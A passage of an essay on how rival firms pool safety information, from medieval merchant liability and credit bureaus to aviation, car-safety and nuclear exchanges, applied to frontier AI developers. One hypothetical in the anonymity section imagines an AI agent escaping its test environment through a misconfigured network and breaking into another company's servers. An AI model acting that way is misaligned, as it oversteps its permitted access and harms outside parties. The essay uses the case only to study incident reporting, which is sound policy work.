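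Its role at the Champagne fairs is also doubtful. Greif says the fair authorities gave up their legal rights over visiting merchants and left them to the law of their own communities. That is hard to reconcile with the public courts that Edwards and Ogilvie describe. In 1245, for instance, the count granted Roman, Tuscan, Lombard and Provençal merchants at one of the Provins fairs the privilege of answering only to him or his deputy.

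The counts of Champagne and their officials sometimes threatened whole communities. After some Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, the count threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza unless the victims were compensated. In the 1280s the fair-wardens threatened everyone from Artois because a toll-keeper there had imprisoned a merchant from Ypres. But these cases concerned safety on the road, and the threats came from a ruler or his officials, so collective liability at Champagne looks more like a tool of public authorities than a substitute for them.

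### Proving where a stranger came from

A lender who relied on a borrower's town to answer for his debt had to know which town he came from. People often forged documents, there were no photographs, and most commoners had no surname. Merchants from the same town therefore travelled together, lodged together and witnessed each other's contracts. At the Champagne fairs, many communities had their own scribes, and a contract in a scribe's handwriting proved that a member of his community had taken on the debt. A merchant's dialect also helped show where he came from. In Bruges, landlords were liable for the contracts of foreign merchants who rented their houses, so they had good reason to find out who their tenants were.

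A town also had to be able to punish its members. Under the charters of Pontefract (1194), Leeds (1208) and Great Yarmouth (1272), a merchant whose default caused another member's goods to be seized had to compensate that member. If the defaulter refused, the town confiscated his property and expelled him. Expulsion was a serious punishment because it was hard to join another town. A newcomer had to pay taxes for at least ten years to become a citizen of Venice, and citizenship of Genoa took three years.

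Collective liability also affected who could act as a neutral judge. A town with merchants abroad took a risk if it judged a dispute between two foreigners, because the loser's town might retaliate against those merchants. Florence let only Florentines ask its courts to impound foreigners' goods. The courts of the Champagne and English fairs judged disputes between foreigners, and these places had no long-distance merchants of their own to protect. Greif thinks this advantage explains why most of the great fairs grew up in such places.

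### Why the system weakened

Greif (1997), in *On the Social Foundations and Historical Development of Institutions*, traces the later move to individual liability partly to the size of communities, differences among their members and movement between communities. Greif (2006) adds that the system undermined itself by helping trade and towns to grow.

A large town had more trade to lose, so the threat against it was stronger. In Italy and Germany, this eventually reduced the need to impound goods. By the early fourteenth century, Florence gave foreign merchants a month to leave before it allowed seizures. But the people of a large town no longer all knew each other, and outsiders learned enough about the town to pass as members. In England, people who lived near a town apparently claimed to belong to it, cheated their trading partners and went home, beyond the reach of the town's courts.

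In 1275 merchants from Leicester were summoned to the court of the St Ives fair for the debt of Thomas Coventry. They denied that he had ever been one of them. Shortly afterwards Coventry came to the fair, admitted that he was from Leicester and sued the original plaintiffs for accusing him falsely. The plaintiffs replied that they were from London and so outside the court's jurisdiction. In a study of the fair quoted by Greif, the historian Ellen Moore describes long disputes over membership, with "everyone scurrying to disclaim responsibility for the obligation".

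Greif also points out that the number of debts English merchants registered with the royal chancery, an expensive alternative, rose 43-fold between 1257 and 1271. The rise was only from one debt to 43, so it is weak evidence that the older system was failing.

Defaulters also ran away. Between 1254 and 1298, Florence signed at least 12 treaties with other Italian cities that let each side detain the other's fugitive merchants.

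Rich merchants had another objection. They could borrow on their own names, so they gained little from the town's guarantee, but foreign courts could seize their goods abroad for other men's debts. In 1296 some Florentine merchants who needed to pass through Bologna proposed a toll that would fall almost entirely on their own goods, to settle a dispute in which they had probably played no part. By then rich merchants had gained political control of Florence. Florence, Venice, Genoa and most of the cities of Tuscany and Lombardy had already agreed in 1279 to abolish the system.

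England abolished collective liability for debt in 1275. The English state acknowledged in a statute of 1283 that merchants were becoming poor because they had no quick way to recover debts. It took a long time to build a good replacement, and in the 1360s the mayor of London was still writing letters that invoked the old system.

### What insiders gained by keeping others out

Organisations such as guilds often represented their towns in these disputes. A merchant guild was an association of traders who shared certain privileges. Greif says that guilds at first protected their members' property, but that some, such as the Hanseatic League of German trading towns, later used their power to prevent competition.

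Ogilvie and Edwards also see organised merchants as a threat to open trade. They argue that the Champagne fairs succeeded partly because the counts earned enough from the fairs that they did not need to sell privileges to interest groups that would have limited trade.

Towns also treated outsiders badly in other ways. German courts widely discriminated against non-local merchants, whom they called guests. London got its own merchants exempted from collective liability in the 1130s but kept the right to seize everyone else's goods.

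Groups that vouch for their members have at least two reasons to exclude others. If members share liability, each newcomer is another person whose debts they may have to pay. Expulsion is also a penalty only if members earn something that outsiders don't. Like the record-keeping judge, a voluntary community cannot impose a penalty greater than the value of membership, as Masten and Prüfer note. With a discount factor of 0.9, a member who earns 1 a year more than outsiders loses 9 by being expelled. If competition from new members halves that advantage, he loses only 4.5, and a fraud worth 6 becomes worth committing. A group may therefore truly need to stay closed to keep its members honest, but it can also give that reason when its aim is to keep out competitors.

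A new trader takes business from the old ones, but a developer that joins an exchange of safety findings brings findings that the others lack, which can make membership worth more. This is less true if membership also brings a commercial advantage, such as a reputation for safety that helps win government contracts. Members would then have a reason to turn rivals away, and could easily present this as caution. A published entry standard, applied by somebody who doesn't compete with the applicant, would make such exclusions harder.

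### Shared liability among AI developers

With only six developers, it is easier to confirm that a company is what it claims to be than to decide whose conduct it should answer for. A finding might leak through a contractor, a cloud provider or an employee who has moved to a rival. Unless the rules settle in advance who answers for such leaks, members will probably argue about it much as the merchants at St Ives did.

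Developers could copy the medieval arrangement by paying into a common fund that compensates the victim of a leak. Each would then have a reason to inspect how the others handle shared findings, and to insist that the guilty member repay the fund. An accident at one nuclear plant can similarly harm every operator, even without a fund. But shared liability also gives members a reason to deny that a leak happened or to help hide it. The medieval system partly guarded against this, because the victim's own court also examined the claim.

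A fund, like a record-keeper, would do much less to prevent developers from withholding information. Greif finds no evidence that towns answered for their merchants' conduct as agents, where an honest merchant could act in many different ways and a failure was hard to prove. Towns answered for specific obligations such as debts, which a court could check against a contract. An obligation not to pass on a report is fairly specific, but one to "share what matters" leaves each developer much discretion.

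The largest developers may also be the least willing to join, just as the rich merchants of Florence were the keenest to leave. A leading company already has a reputation, and it would have to guarantee the conduct of smaller firms whose security it doesn't control. Joining would be more attractive if each member contributed in proportion to the risk it brings, but somebody would have to assess that risk. A body that builds no models would be best placed to do this, for much the same reason that foreign merchants took their disputes to towns without long-distance traders.

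## Credit bureaus: how competing lenders pool what they know

Many lenders that compete for the same borrowers give credit bureaus detailed records of which customers repay. A bureau combines these records into a file on each borrower and sells reports to lenders deciding whether to make a loan. Credit reporting is probably the oldest large-scale example of rivals giving valuable private information to a third party.

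The New York silk merchant Lewis Tappan founded a forerunner of the credit bureau, the Mercantile Agency, in 1841. Correspondents around the country, many of them local lawyers, wrote to him about the wealth and character of shopkeepers. City wholesalers paid to consult these reports before they sold goods on credit. Most of the information came from the correspondents, so the wholesalers were mainly splitting the cost of an investigator rather than pooling their own knowledge.

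Modern bureaus depend on lenders' own files. *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2005) reports that fewer than 20 percent of the countries in its survey had a private bureau before 1950 and more than 60 percent had one by the turn of the century.

### What a lender gains and loses by sharing

*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models why lenders would share information about borrowers voluntarily. In the model, each bank knows which of its local customers are good risks but knows nothing about people who have just moved to town. If the banks exchange files, each can judge newcomers as well as it judges locals. But each bank also loses its advantage over its own customers, because other lenders can now see which ones are safe and offer them cheaper loans.

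A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these effects compare. Each of two towns has one bank and 100 loan applicants a year. Eighty applicants are safe, and the bank earns 10 on each loan to them. The other 20 are risky, and the bank loses an average of 50 on each loan to them. The bank can tell safe locals from risky ones, but 20 of the 100 applicants have just arrived from the other town. If the same share of newcomers is risky, lending to all of them would earn 16 × 10 and lose 4 × 50, a net loss of 40. Charging them more might not help, since the safe ones would be the first to refuse. The bank therefore turns newcomers away and earns 64 × 10 = 640 from its safe locals.

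Now suppose the banks pool their files. Each can lend to all 80 safe applicants, but competition cuts the profit on each loan to 9. The bank earns 80 × 9 = 720, so it gains by sharing. If competition cut the profit to 7, it would earn only 560 and would prefer to keep its files to itself.

| Newcomers per 100 applicants | Profit without sharing | Profit with sharing, weak competition (9 per loan) | Profit with sharing, strong competition (7 per loan) |
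|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 760 | 720 | 560 |
| 20 | 640 | 720 | 560 |
| 40 | 480 | 720 | 560 |

In this example, sharing is profitable if the percentage of applicants who are newcomers is larger than the percentage of profit per loan that competition takes away. Pagano and Jappelli likewise found that lenders have more reason to share when borrowers move often and differ a lot from one another, when the market is large and when information technology is better. Lenders have less reason to share when they fear that new lenders will enter the market. People move house relatively often in Canada, Australia, Sweden and the United States, and these countries have a lot of credit reporting per person. This is only weak support for the result, because countries differ in many other ways.

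Even when both banks gain from sharing, each would do better by reading the other's files and hiding its own. It would earn 10 on each of its 64 safe locals, whom no other lender could identify, and 9 on each of the 16 safe newcomers, or 784 in total. The bank that shared alone would earn 9 on each of its 64 safe locals, or 576. A reciprocity rule eliminates these one-sided outcomes, so each bank must choose between 720 if both share and 640 if neither does. Two AI developers deciding whether to share jailbreaks have the same incentive to use each other's findings while withholding their own.

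### When a record changes what borrowers do

A shared record can also make borrowers more likely to repay. Brown and Zehnder (2006), in *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, set up a laboratory credit market in which no outside authority could enforce repayment. They compared markets with and without a registry of borrowers' records, and varied whether the same lender and borrower could deal with each other repeatedly.

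When borrowers and lenders couldn't deal with each other repeatedly, the market without a credit registry collapsed, because lenders rightly expected borrowers to default. A registry significantly increased both repayment and lending. When repeated dealing was possible, borrowers repaid to protect their relationship with the lender. The registry then made little difference to how well the market worked, though it reduced the profit lenders could extract from these relationships.

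In *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, Liao, Martin and Wang tested a similar effect on real borrowers. In two field experiments, warning borrowers about credit reporting reduced default rates by 3.7 to 7 percentage points. The reduction was about as large when the warning came after people had taken the loan, which suggests that it changed how borrowers behaved rather than only deterring riskier people from borrowing.

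More information does not always strengthen this effect. Jappelli and Pagano describe a model in which borrowers try harder to repay when banks share only records of past defaults, because a default marks the borrower as a bad risk. If the banks also share which borrowers are good risks, a good borrower has less to fear from a single default.

Brown and Zehnder's result is another reason to doubt that frontier developers need much of a record of each other's breaches, because they deal with each other repeatedly. But the people who misuse their models are more like borrowers who never come back. Someone who loses an account with one developer for writing malware can open an account with another that knows nothing about them. Pagano and Jappelli's model implies that developers should be most willing to share information about threats like this, which move easily between companies.

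### Who joined a voluntary bureau, and when

The model is hard to test on real lenders because researchers can rarely see what a lender did before it joined a bureau. Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland could test it in *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (2021) because PayNet, an American bureau founded in 2001, required new members to hand over their past files. PayNet covers loans and leases for equipment such as trucks, computers and farm machinery. The study follows 218 lenders that joined between 2001 and 2014, using the credit files of 20,000 randomly chosen borrowers.

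Liberti and colleagues measure how often borrowers in each market change lenders. They expect borrowers to switch rarely where other lenders cannot tell who is a good risk, so they treat a low switching rate as a sign that current lenders have valuable private knowledge. In the typical market, only 3 percent of borrowers switched in a given quarter, about half the rate for credit cards.

The timing fits the model well. Lenders waited 5.2 years on average before joining. A lender had less to lose if borrowers in its existing markets already switched lenders often, and lenders joined about 1.5 years earlier when this rate was one standard deviation higher. A lender had less to gain if borrowers switched often in the markets it might enter, and lenders joined about 1.6 years later when that rate was one standard deviation higher. Small lenders and those that specialised in a few types of equipment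 also joined later, probably because they relied more on private knowledge of their customers.

The 23 lenders that joined in 2001 and 2002 shared their files without knowing what they would receive in return. Wells Fargo explained its decision by saying "somebody has to take a leap of faith". These lenders tended to be large and to lend in many regions using statistical models, for which more data is especially useful.

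Lenders outside the bureau lost business as membership grew. Once another lender had shared a borrower's file, the chance that the borrower would leave a non-member in a given quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points, or nearly a quarter of the average rate. When the number of members in its markets doubled, a non-member lost roughly an eighth of its market share, and the proportion of its borrowers who were behind on payments rose by half a percentage point as its more reliable borrowers left. Non-members joined sooner when more of their competitors had joined.

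Lenders chose when to join, so other differences between them may explain part of this pattern, although the results held in several alternative tests. PayNet has no data from lenders that never joined. The non-members in the study all joined later, so the study can't show how well a lender could have done by never joining. Two of the ten largest lenders had not joined by 2014.

I expect the pressure to join a pool to be weaker for AI developers than for lenders. If a pool's members shut out known attackers, more attackers may go to a developer outside it, much as bad borrowers stayed with lenders outside PayNet. But a lender loses money on its own bad loans, while most of the harm from a misused model falls on other people. Unless customers, insurers or courts make the developer pay for that harm, it could stay outside the pool without losing much.

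### What a reciprocity rule can enforce

PayNet admits only lenders that agree to share all past, present and future credit files. It enforces this in several ways:

- It draws the data directly from members' internal systems, after testing the connection.
- It audits members regularly and compares their records with those of other lenders to similar borrowers.
- It checks for missing loans in the public filings that American lenders make to establish a claim on collateral.
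- It excludes members that misreport, and they also risk lawsuits from borrowers and other members.

The bureau also limits what a member can take out. Members have to buy reports one at a time, so a lender can't join, copy everything and leave. Reports don't name the lender behind each loan, a protection that pools of aviation safety data also use. PayNet also doesn't collect interest rates, so members don't have to reveal their prices to each other.

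These rules make it hard for a member to contribute nothing, or to contribute only its worst customers' files. They would be much less effective if the bureau asked members for opinions. *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) shows what can happen when lenders have to share their judgments with competitors.

Their evidence comes from Argentina, where every bank had to rate each borrower from 1, the safest, to 5 and report the rating to the central bank. A loan more than 90 days overdue had to get at least a 3, but banks could choose freely between 1 and 2. Their choices helped predict default. In the sample, 21 percent of borrowers rated 2 defaulted within six months, compared with 3.6 percent of those rated 1.

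Until 1998 the central bank shared ratings only for borrowers who owed more than $200,000 or were in default. In April of that year it announced that it would also share ratings for the remaining borrowers, about 540,000 of them, and in July it began. For the three months in between, banks knew that competitors would see their ratings of these borrowers but could not yet see their competitors' ratings. Any unusual changes in that period were therefore unlikely to come from banks learning what other banks thought.

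Giannetti and colleagues compared 389 borrowers who owed between $150,000 and $200,000 with 1,375 who owed between $200,000 and $250,000, whose ratings competitors could already see. They found that banks changed ratings in both directions:

- Banks became 3 percentage points more likely to downgrade a borrower with a 1 and no other lender, compared with an average rate of 1.6 percent. Local banks, which had the most private knowledge to protect, accounted for the whole effect.
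- Banks became 8.9 percentage points more likely to upgrade a borrower with a 2 and several lenders, compared with an average rate of 19 percent. A bad rating might have led the other lenders to withdraw their money, leaving the borrower unable to repay anyone.

The sample is fairly small, and the simplest comparison of downgrades is significant only at the 10 percent level. But the whole pattern is hard to explain innocently. The unusual changes stopped once sharing began, and banks did not become more likely to move borrowers from a rating of 1 to the ratings that depended on missed payments. The new ratings also predicted defaults worse than the old ones, when they should have predicted them better if banks had merely been updating old ratings.

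The downgrades also seem to have worked. Downgraded borrowers started fewer relationships with new lenders than other borrowers did, and became more dependent on local banks. The central bank checked a random sample of each bank's loans every month, but it would have been very hard for an auditor to prove that a particular loan rated 2 should have been rated 1.

Argentina's registry was compulsory, so banks did not face expulsion for misreporting. Liberti and colleagues argue that PayNet's checks prevent this kind of manipulation. They are probably right, but PayNet's information is also easier to check. It collects contracts and payment histories and calculates its own credit scores from them, so its auditors never have to decide whether a lender's opinion was sincere. A reciprocity rule can force members to contribute, and audits can show whether their facts are accurate, but neither does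 much to stop a member from misrepresenting its judgment.

### Why safety data are harder to pool

A missed payment has a date and an amount, and the borrower usually has a record of it too, but deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability takes judgment. For example, whether a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon depends on which tests the developer runs, how hard the testers try, and how much help counts as serious, so two honest teams could easily disagree. A developer that wants to avoid restrictions on its own model can choose the milder answer, much as Argentine banks chose between a 1 and a 2. The draft severity scale for jailbreaks leaves similar room for discretion.

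Some safety information is more like a loan record, because others can check it. If a developer reports the exact prompt behind a jailbreak, another company can run it and see whether it works. A closed account or a stolen password also leaves a record that an auditor can inspect. A pool could require members to submit these records and have its own staff rate severity, as PayNet does with credit scores. For dangerous capabilities, it could ask for full test results, though members would be more reluctant to share these because they are more sensitive than a rating.

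Even then, members would control what information there was to submit, because they choose what to test. Lenders record missed payments anyway because they want their money back. But a developer that never tests for a capability has no result to contribute, so it can satisfy a reciprocity rule while knowing less than it should. There is also no public register of jailbreaks and near misses that would show what a member had left out.

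Mistakes and lies about dangerous capabilities also take longer to discover than those about credit. Enough borrowers in Argentina defaulted within a year for Giannetti and colleagues to show that credit ratings there had become less informative. The disasters that AI developers most want to prevent are rare and may never have happened before, so a developer could underrate the danger of its models for years without any event proving it wrong.

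## Aviation and car safety: pooling rivals' data with names removed

Air disasters are rare too, so airlines learn much of what they know about danger from near misses. Airlines can learn from each other's near misses, but only if they hear about them. In the United States, NASA collects reports from individual pilots, and the non-profit MITRE holds flight data from competing airlines. Car makers have since copied the airlines' arrangement with MITRE.

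On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying to Dulles airport near Washington. The controller cleared it for the approach 44 miles from the airport, on a route without clearly defined minimum altitudes, and the approach chart showed the altitude limits poorly. The crew descended too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died, according to Code7700, a website for pilots.

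A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. United probably wasn't trying to hide the danger. According to Flying's *ASRS*, the industry had no general way to share such information, and the crash prompted the creation of one the next year.

### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. Pilots who reported their own mistakes would have had to tell the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the FAA expected more reports if NASA received them, because NASA could keep the reporter anonymous. The two agencies signed an agreement that August. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting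 System (ASRS), which is run by NASA, an agency that understands aviation but can't punish pilots.

Controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can also file reports. NASA handles a report in roughly this order:

1. It checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report on with the names still attached. Crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA.
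2. If the hazard is urgent, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts the FAA and others promptly.
3. An analyst studies the report and may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and sends it back to him as a receipt. It keeps no copy.
5. It deletes everything else that could identify the people involved. NASA (2017) lists companies among the details it removes.
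6. According to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, NASA adds most reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

NASA had received more than 1.3 million reports by May 2017. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

The reporter gets two protections. The FAA may not use his report, or anything derived from it, to take action against him, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. And if the FAA learns of his mistake some other way, it may still find that he broke a rule, but it won't fine him or suspend his certificate, provided that

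- he broke the rule by accident
- the case involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA had not found him in violation in the previous five years
- he can prove that he sent NASA a report within 10 days.

The stamped strip is his proof. Only he has it, so he decides whether to reveal that he filed a report.

The waiver makes a report a kind of insurance. Suppose a suspension would cost a pilot $20,000 and there is a 5 percent chance that the FAA will learn of his mistake from someone else. Filing a report is worth $1,000 to him, for perhaps half an hour's work. But if nobody else could have noticed the mistake, the waiver is worth nothing. Pilots usually have a colleague in the cockpit and a controller watching their altitude. An AI developer whose model nearly does something dangerous in an internal test may have no outside witness, so a similar waiver would give it less reason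 to report.

Pilots can also report to the ASRS without asking their employers, so the system doesn't depend on airlines' willingness to share. Employees of AI developers could do the same if somebody built a channel for them, although they would need protection from their employers as well as from regulators.

Voluntary reports are poor evidence of how common a problem is. If reports of aircraft descending too early double, pilots may be making the mistake more often or only reporting it more often. To tell the difference, analysts need data from flights on which nobody filed a report.

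### Flight data from competing airlines

NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, a web page from the US road-safety regulator, describes the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) as a collaboration between the FAA, the aviation industry and MITRE that began in 2007. Airlines contribute data that their aircraft record automatically, such as speed and altitude, and MITRE looks for hazards common to several airlines. It can find, for example, that aircraft from many airlines come in too fast at the same runway, even if no pilot thought this worth reporting. These recordings involve no judgment that an airline could shade, unlike the ratings that Argentine banks gave their borrowers.

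Such complete data are also riskier for the airline that supplies them. A regulator could search them for violations, and a rival could use them in its advertising. ASIAS's rules reduce these risks. The FAA and the industry govern the program jointly, so the regulator can't search the data at will. MITRE releases combined results, so an airline can compare itself with the industry but not with a named competitor. The rules also forbid ranking carriers.

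Without the last rule, airlines might leave the pool one by one. The airline at the bottom of a ranking would lose customers by staying, so it would have a reason to leave. The next-worst airline would then be at the bottom and have the same reason. Weak airlines would instead stay if passengers took an airline's absence as a sign of danger, but few passengers know which airlines belong to ASIAS, so leaving would probably do little harm. However, the ban prevents travellers from using the industry's best safety data to choose an airline.

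### What car makers give MITRE

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is modelled on ASIAS. It studies driver assistance systems, such as automatic emergency braking. Car makers formed it in 2018 with MITRE and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Eleven makers now take part, including Toyota, Ford and General Motors, but not Tesla or Volkswagen.

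MITRE organises the partnership, and stores and analyses the data. Makers define these systems differently, so MITRE works with each one to translate its records into common definitions. MITRE also assures members that nobody will use their data for competitive advantage. Each maker receives the combined results and can compare its own cars with the average.

MITRE does much of its work for federal agencies, so carmakers might worry that it would side with the regulator. The partnership's rules limit this risk. NHTSA has one vote, like every carmaker, and the board acts only by consensus. The government pays all the costs, and members can leave at any time. These rules make joining cheap and fairly safe, but the consensus rule also lets any member block a study that might embarrass it.

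Carmakers also don't have to report their own failures, because the crash reports come from the police. The makers tell MITRE which systems each car was built with. A maker that wanted to hide its failures would have to falsify those equipment records, and even then the police would still have the crash reports. AI developers have no equivalent of these police reports, so a custodian would depend on each developer to hand over evidence of its own models' failures.

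### What the pooled data showed

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) contains the partnership's latest estimates of how many crashes these systems prevent. Nine carmakers supplied records of 98 million vehicles, covering 168 models from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these records by vehicle identification number to 21.2 million crashes that police in 16 states had reported between 2016 and 2023. It found 7.7 million vehicles in both sets of records, of which 2.1 million had been in crashes relevant to the study.

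Police reports don't show how far each car had driven, and a car that is on the road more will crash more. The study therefore compares two kinds of crash. Automatic braking should stop a car from hitting the one in front, but it does little to stop another driver from hitting that car from behind. The number of times cars are struck from behind is therefore a rough measure of how much they are on the road. The calculation is

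odds ratio = (A ÷ B) ÷ (C ÷ D)

effectiveness = 1 − odds ratio

where A is how often cars with the system hit the car in front and B is how often they were hit from behind, and C and D are the same counts for cars without it.

Suppose cars with automatic braking hit the car in front 300 times and were hit from behind 1,000 times, while the counts for cars without it were 600 and 1,000. The odds ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, so the system prevents about half of these crashes. PARTS also used a statistical model to adjust for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. It made a further correction for cars from 2020 onwards, because so few of them lacked the systems.

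| System | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | 49.1% fewer | 55.3% fewer | 41.8% fewer |
| Automatic braking for pedestrians | 8.5% fewer | 7.9% fewer | 10.0% fewer |
| Lane departure warning only | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% fewer | 9.2% fewer | No clear effect |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% fewer | 10.6% fewer | 12% fewer |

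Each row covers only the type of crash the system is meant to prevent. The first figure for pedestrians (including cyclists) leaves out crashes with no apparent injuries, because police reports often miss them.

Automatic braking also seems to have improved. It prevented 45.5 percent of relevant crashes in cars from 2015 to 2017 and 51.6 percent in cars from 2021 to 2023. The report's summary gives 44 and 53 percent, but PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same vehicles, found 46 and 52 percent, so the smaller improvement is more likely to be right. None of these studies could determine whether a driver had switched a system off. The estimates therefore apply to cars equipped with a system, and its effect when switched on could be larger. This matters most for lane keeping, which drivers use less than the other systems.

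PARTS's newest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026), looks for conditions in which cars with these systems crash unusually often. For automatic braking, the conditions included curved roads, ice, snow and older drivers. The study didn't measure effectiveness directly, and other differences between drivers or roads may explain some of the pattern. But it gives carmakers specific weaknesses to investigate without revealing whose cars have them.

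A large carmaker could have found some of this alone. PARTS calculated that it could have detected any of the differences it tested for ordinary automatic braking with about a tenth of the crashes in its sample. In May 2026, General Motors and the University of Michigan published a study of more than 700,000 crashes involving GM's own vehicles. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that the driver assistance features reduced injury crashes by 14 to 57 percent.

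Pooling matters more when crashes are less common. PARTS could not show that automatic braking protected pedestrians until January 2025, when it had nearly three times as much data as in its first study. Its later estimate of the effect, 8.5 percent, has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. A maker with a ninth of the data would have had a margin about three times as wide, roughly 14 points, and couldn't have ruled out that the system did nothing. AI developers are in a similar position with rare failures, since each may have seen only one or two cases of what would look like a pattern if somebody combined them.

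### How few firms can share a result

PARTS publishes results for a type of vehicle, such as minivans, only if the data include models from at least three makers. With only two, each could subtract its own crashes from the total and learn the other's, whereas with three it would learn only the sum of the other two. But if one of the three publishes matching figures of its own, the other two can work out each other's.

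The rule removes some detail. For pedestrian braking and the lane systems, PARTS divided the model years into two groups instead of three, partly to protect the makers' identities. The loss is small with nine makers and millions of cars on the road, but it would be much larger in a pool of six AI developers.

Suppose six developers, the number that already exchange findings through the Frontier Model Forum, send incident reports to a custodian that removes the names and circulates the reports. The press has just reported that an AI agent belonging to firm A, one of the six, got out of a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Soon after, the custodian circulates an anonymized report about an agent that left its test environment through a badly configured network.

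Before the news, an outsider would have given each firm a one in six chance of being the source. Suppose the news makes A 20 times as likely to be the source as any other firm. The outsider now puts the chance that A is the source at 20/(20 + 5), or 80 percent. Another member of the pool knows that it didn't send the report, so it puts the chance at 20/(20 + 4), or 83 percent.

| Firms in the pool | Outsider's estimate before the news | Outsider's estimate after the news |
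|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 80% |
| 20 | 5% | 51% |
| 100 | 1% | 17% |

The factor of 20 is invented, and it would be smaller for a type of incident that happens to everyone. But even without any news, a member of a pool of six has only five others to suspect, and may know enough about their products to rule some out.

A wrong guess also does harm. If firm B sent the report, most readers will blame A for a second incident. A can clear its name by denying that it sent the report, but this leaves fewer suspects. If the other four firms also deny sending it, everyone will know that B did.

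Publishing only totals protects firms' anonymity less than it seems to. Suppose six firms normally have two serious incidents each per quarter, 12 in all, and this quarter's total is 19. Readers will assume the extra seven happened at firm A. Firm B can subtract its own two and the usual eight for the other four firms, and conclude that A had nine. Cryptographic methods could produce the same total without a custodian, but members could still do the same subtraction.

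The three-maker rule would protect A better, but it would suppress most new warnings. If each of the six firms independently has a one in ten chance of meeting a certain kind of failure in a given quarter, the chance that at least three meet it that quarter is 1.6 percent. In a pool of 30 firms, it would be 59 percent. Under a similar rule for airlines, United's near miss at Dulles would have stayed secret until crews from two more airlines had made the same mistake.

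Technical detail can also reveal who sent a report. Two airlines may fly the same model of Boeing, so a report about its controls doesn't show which of them sent it. But each frontier developer builds its own models and much of the software around them, so an engineer at a rival might well recognise the developer from a detailed description of a failure. If the custodian removes that description, the report may no longer help anyone fix the problem.

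The source of a jailbreak report is easier to disguise, because one prompt often works on several companies' models. A custodian that receives a jailbreak could ask all six developers to test it, including the one that sent it, and report how many models were vulnerable. If four were, readers could infer little about who found it. This wouldn't work for a stolen password or an escape from a particular test environment, which the other five developers can't reproduce.

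For incidents like these, developers would need protection that works even when everyone knows who they are. The FAA's waiver does this, since a pilot has to show the agency the stamped strip with his name on it to claim the waiver. A custodian can't offer such a waiver. A regulator would have to promise not to penalise a developer that reported promptly, and the developer's customers could still sue unless a law also limited private lawsuits. The FAA's waiver also excludes accidents. If a regulator copied that exclusion for AI, firm A would get no protection for the incident that made the news.

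## Nuclear operators and cyber defenders: two closed exchanges compared

The rules of the airlines' data pool forbid ranking carriers, while American nuclear operators rank each other, but only in private. The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects and grades every plant, and chief executives learn each other's grades. Companies that defend computer networks also exchange warnings in closed groups, but these groups seldom check what their members do. Every American nuclear operator still belongs to INPO, whereas the US government's exchange of cyber warnings lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024.

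### How INPO inspects its members

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power, so it survived. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors wanted to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

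The industry founded INPO that December. Its main activities are:

- **Inspections.** A team visits each plant about every two years. Some of its members are on loan from other operators, so they know the work and can take good ideas home.
- **Grades.** INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.
- **Shared experience.** Members report breakdowns and near misses. INPO's analysts pick out the ones that matter elsewhere and recommend changes, and inspectors later check whether plants have made them.

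INPO's president reads out the grades at a yearly meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of his peers. A bad grade also costs money, because the operators' mutual insurer, which requires its policyholders to belong to INPO, considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO keeps the grades from the public, reasoning that plant managers will be franker with inspectors if they don't expect to read the findings in a newspaper.

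In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the operators' position after Three Mile Island, when another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also makes every operator help pay for a major accident at any plant.

American utilities also rarely competed for customers. In the 1980s most had a local monopoly, and state commissions set their prices, so a utility in Ohio lost no business by teaching one in Pennsylvania to run a reactor better.

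American plants improved their output from less than 60 percent of its potential in 1980 to about 90 percent in 2002. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants, also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught.

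### Peach Bottom

The best test of whether INPO could discipline a member came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. TMIA, a citizens' group critical of the industry, has compiled a timeline of the case, mostly from press reports.

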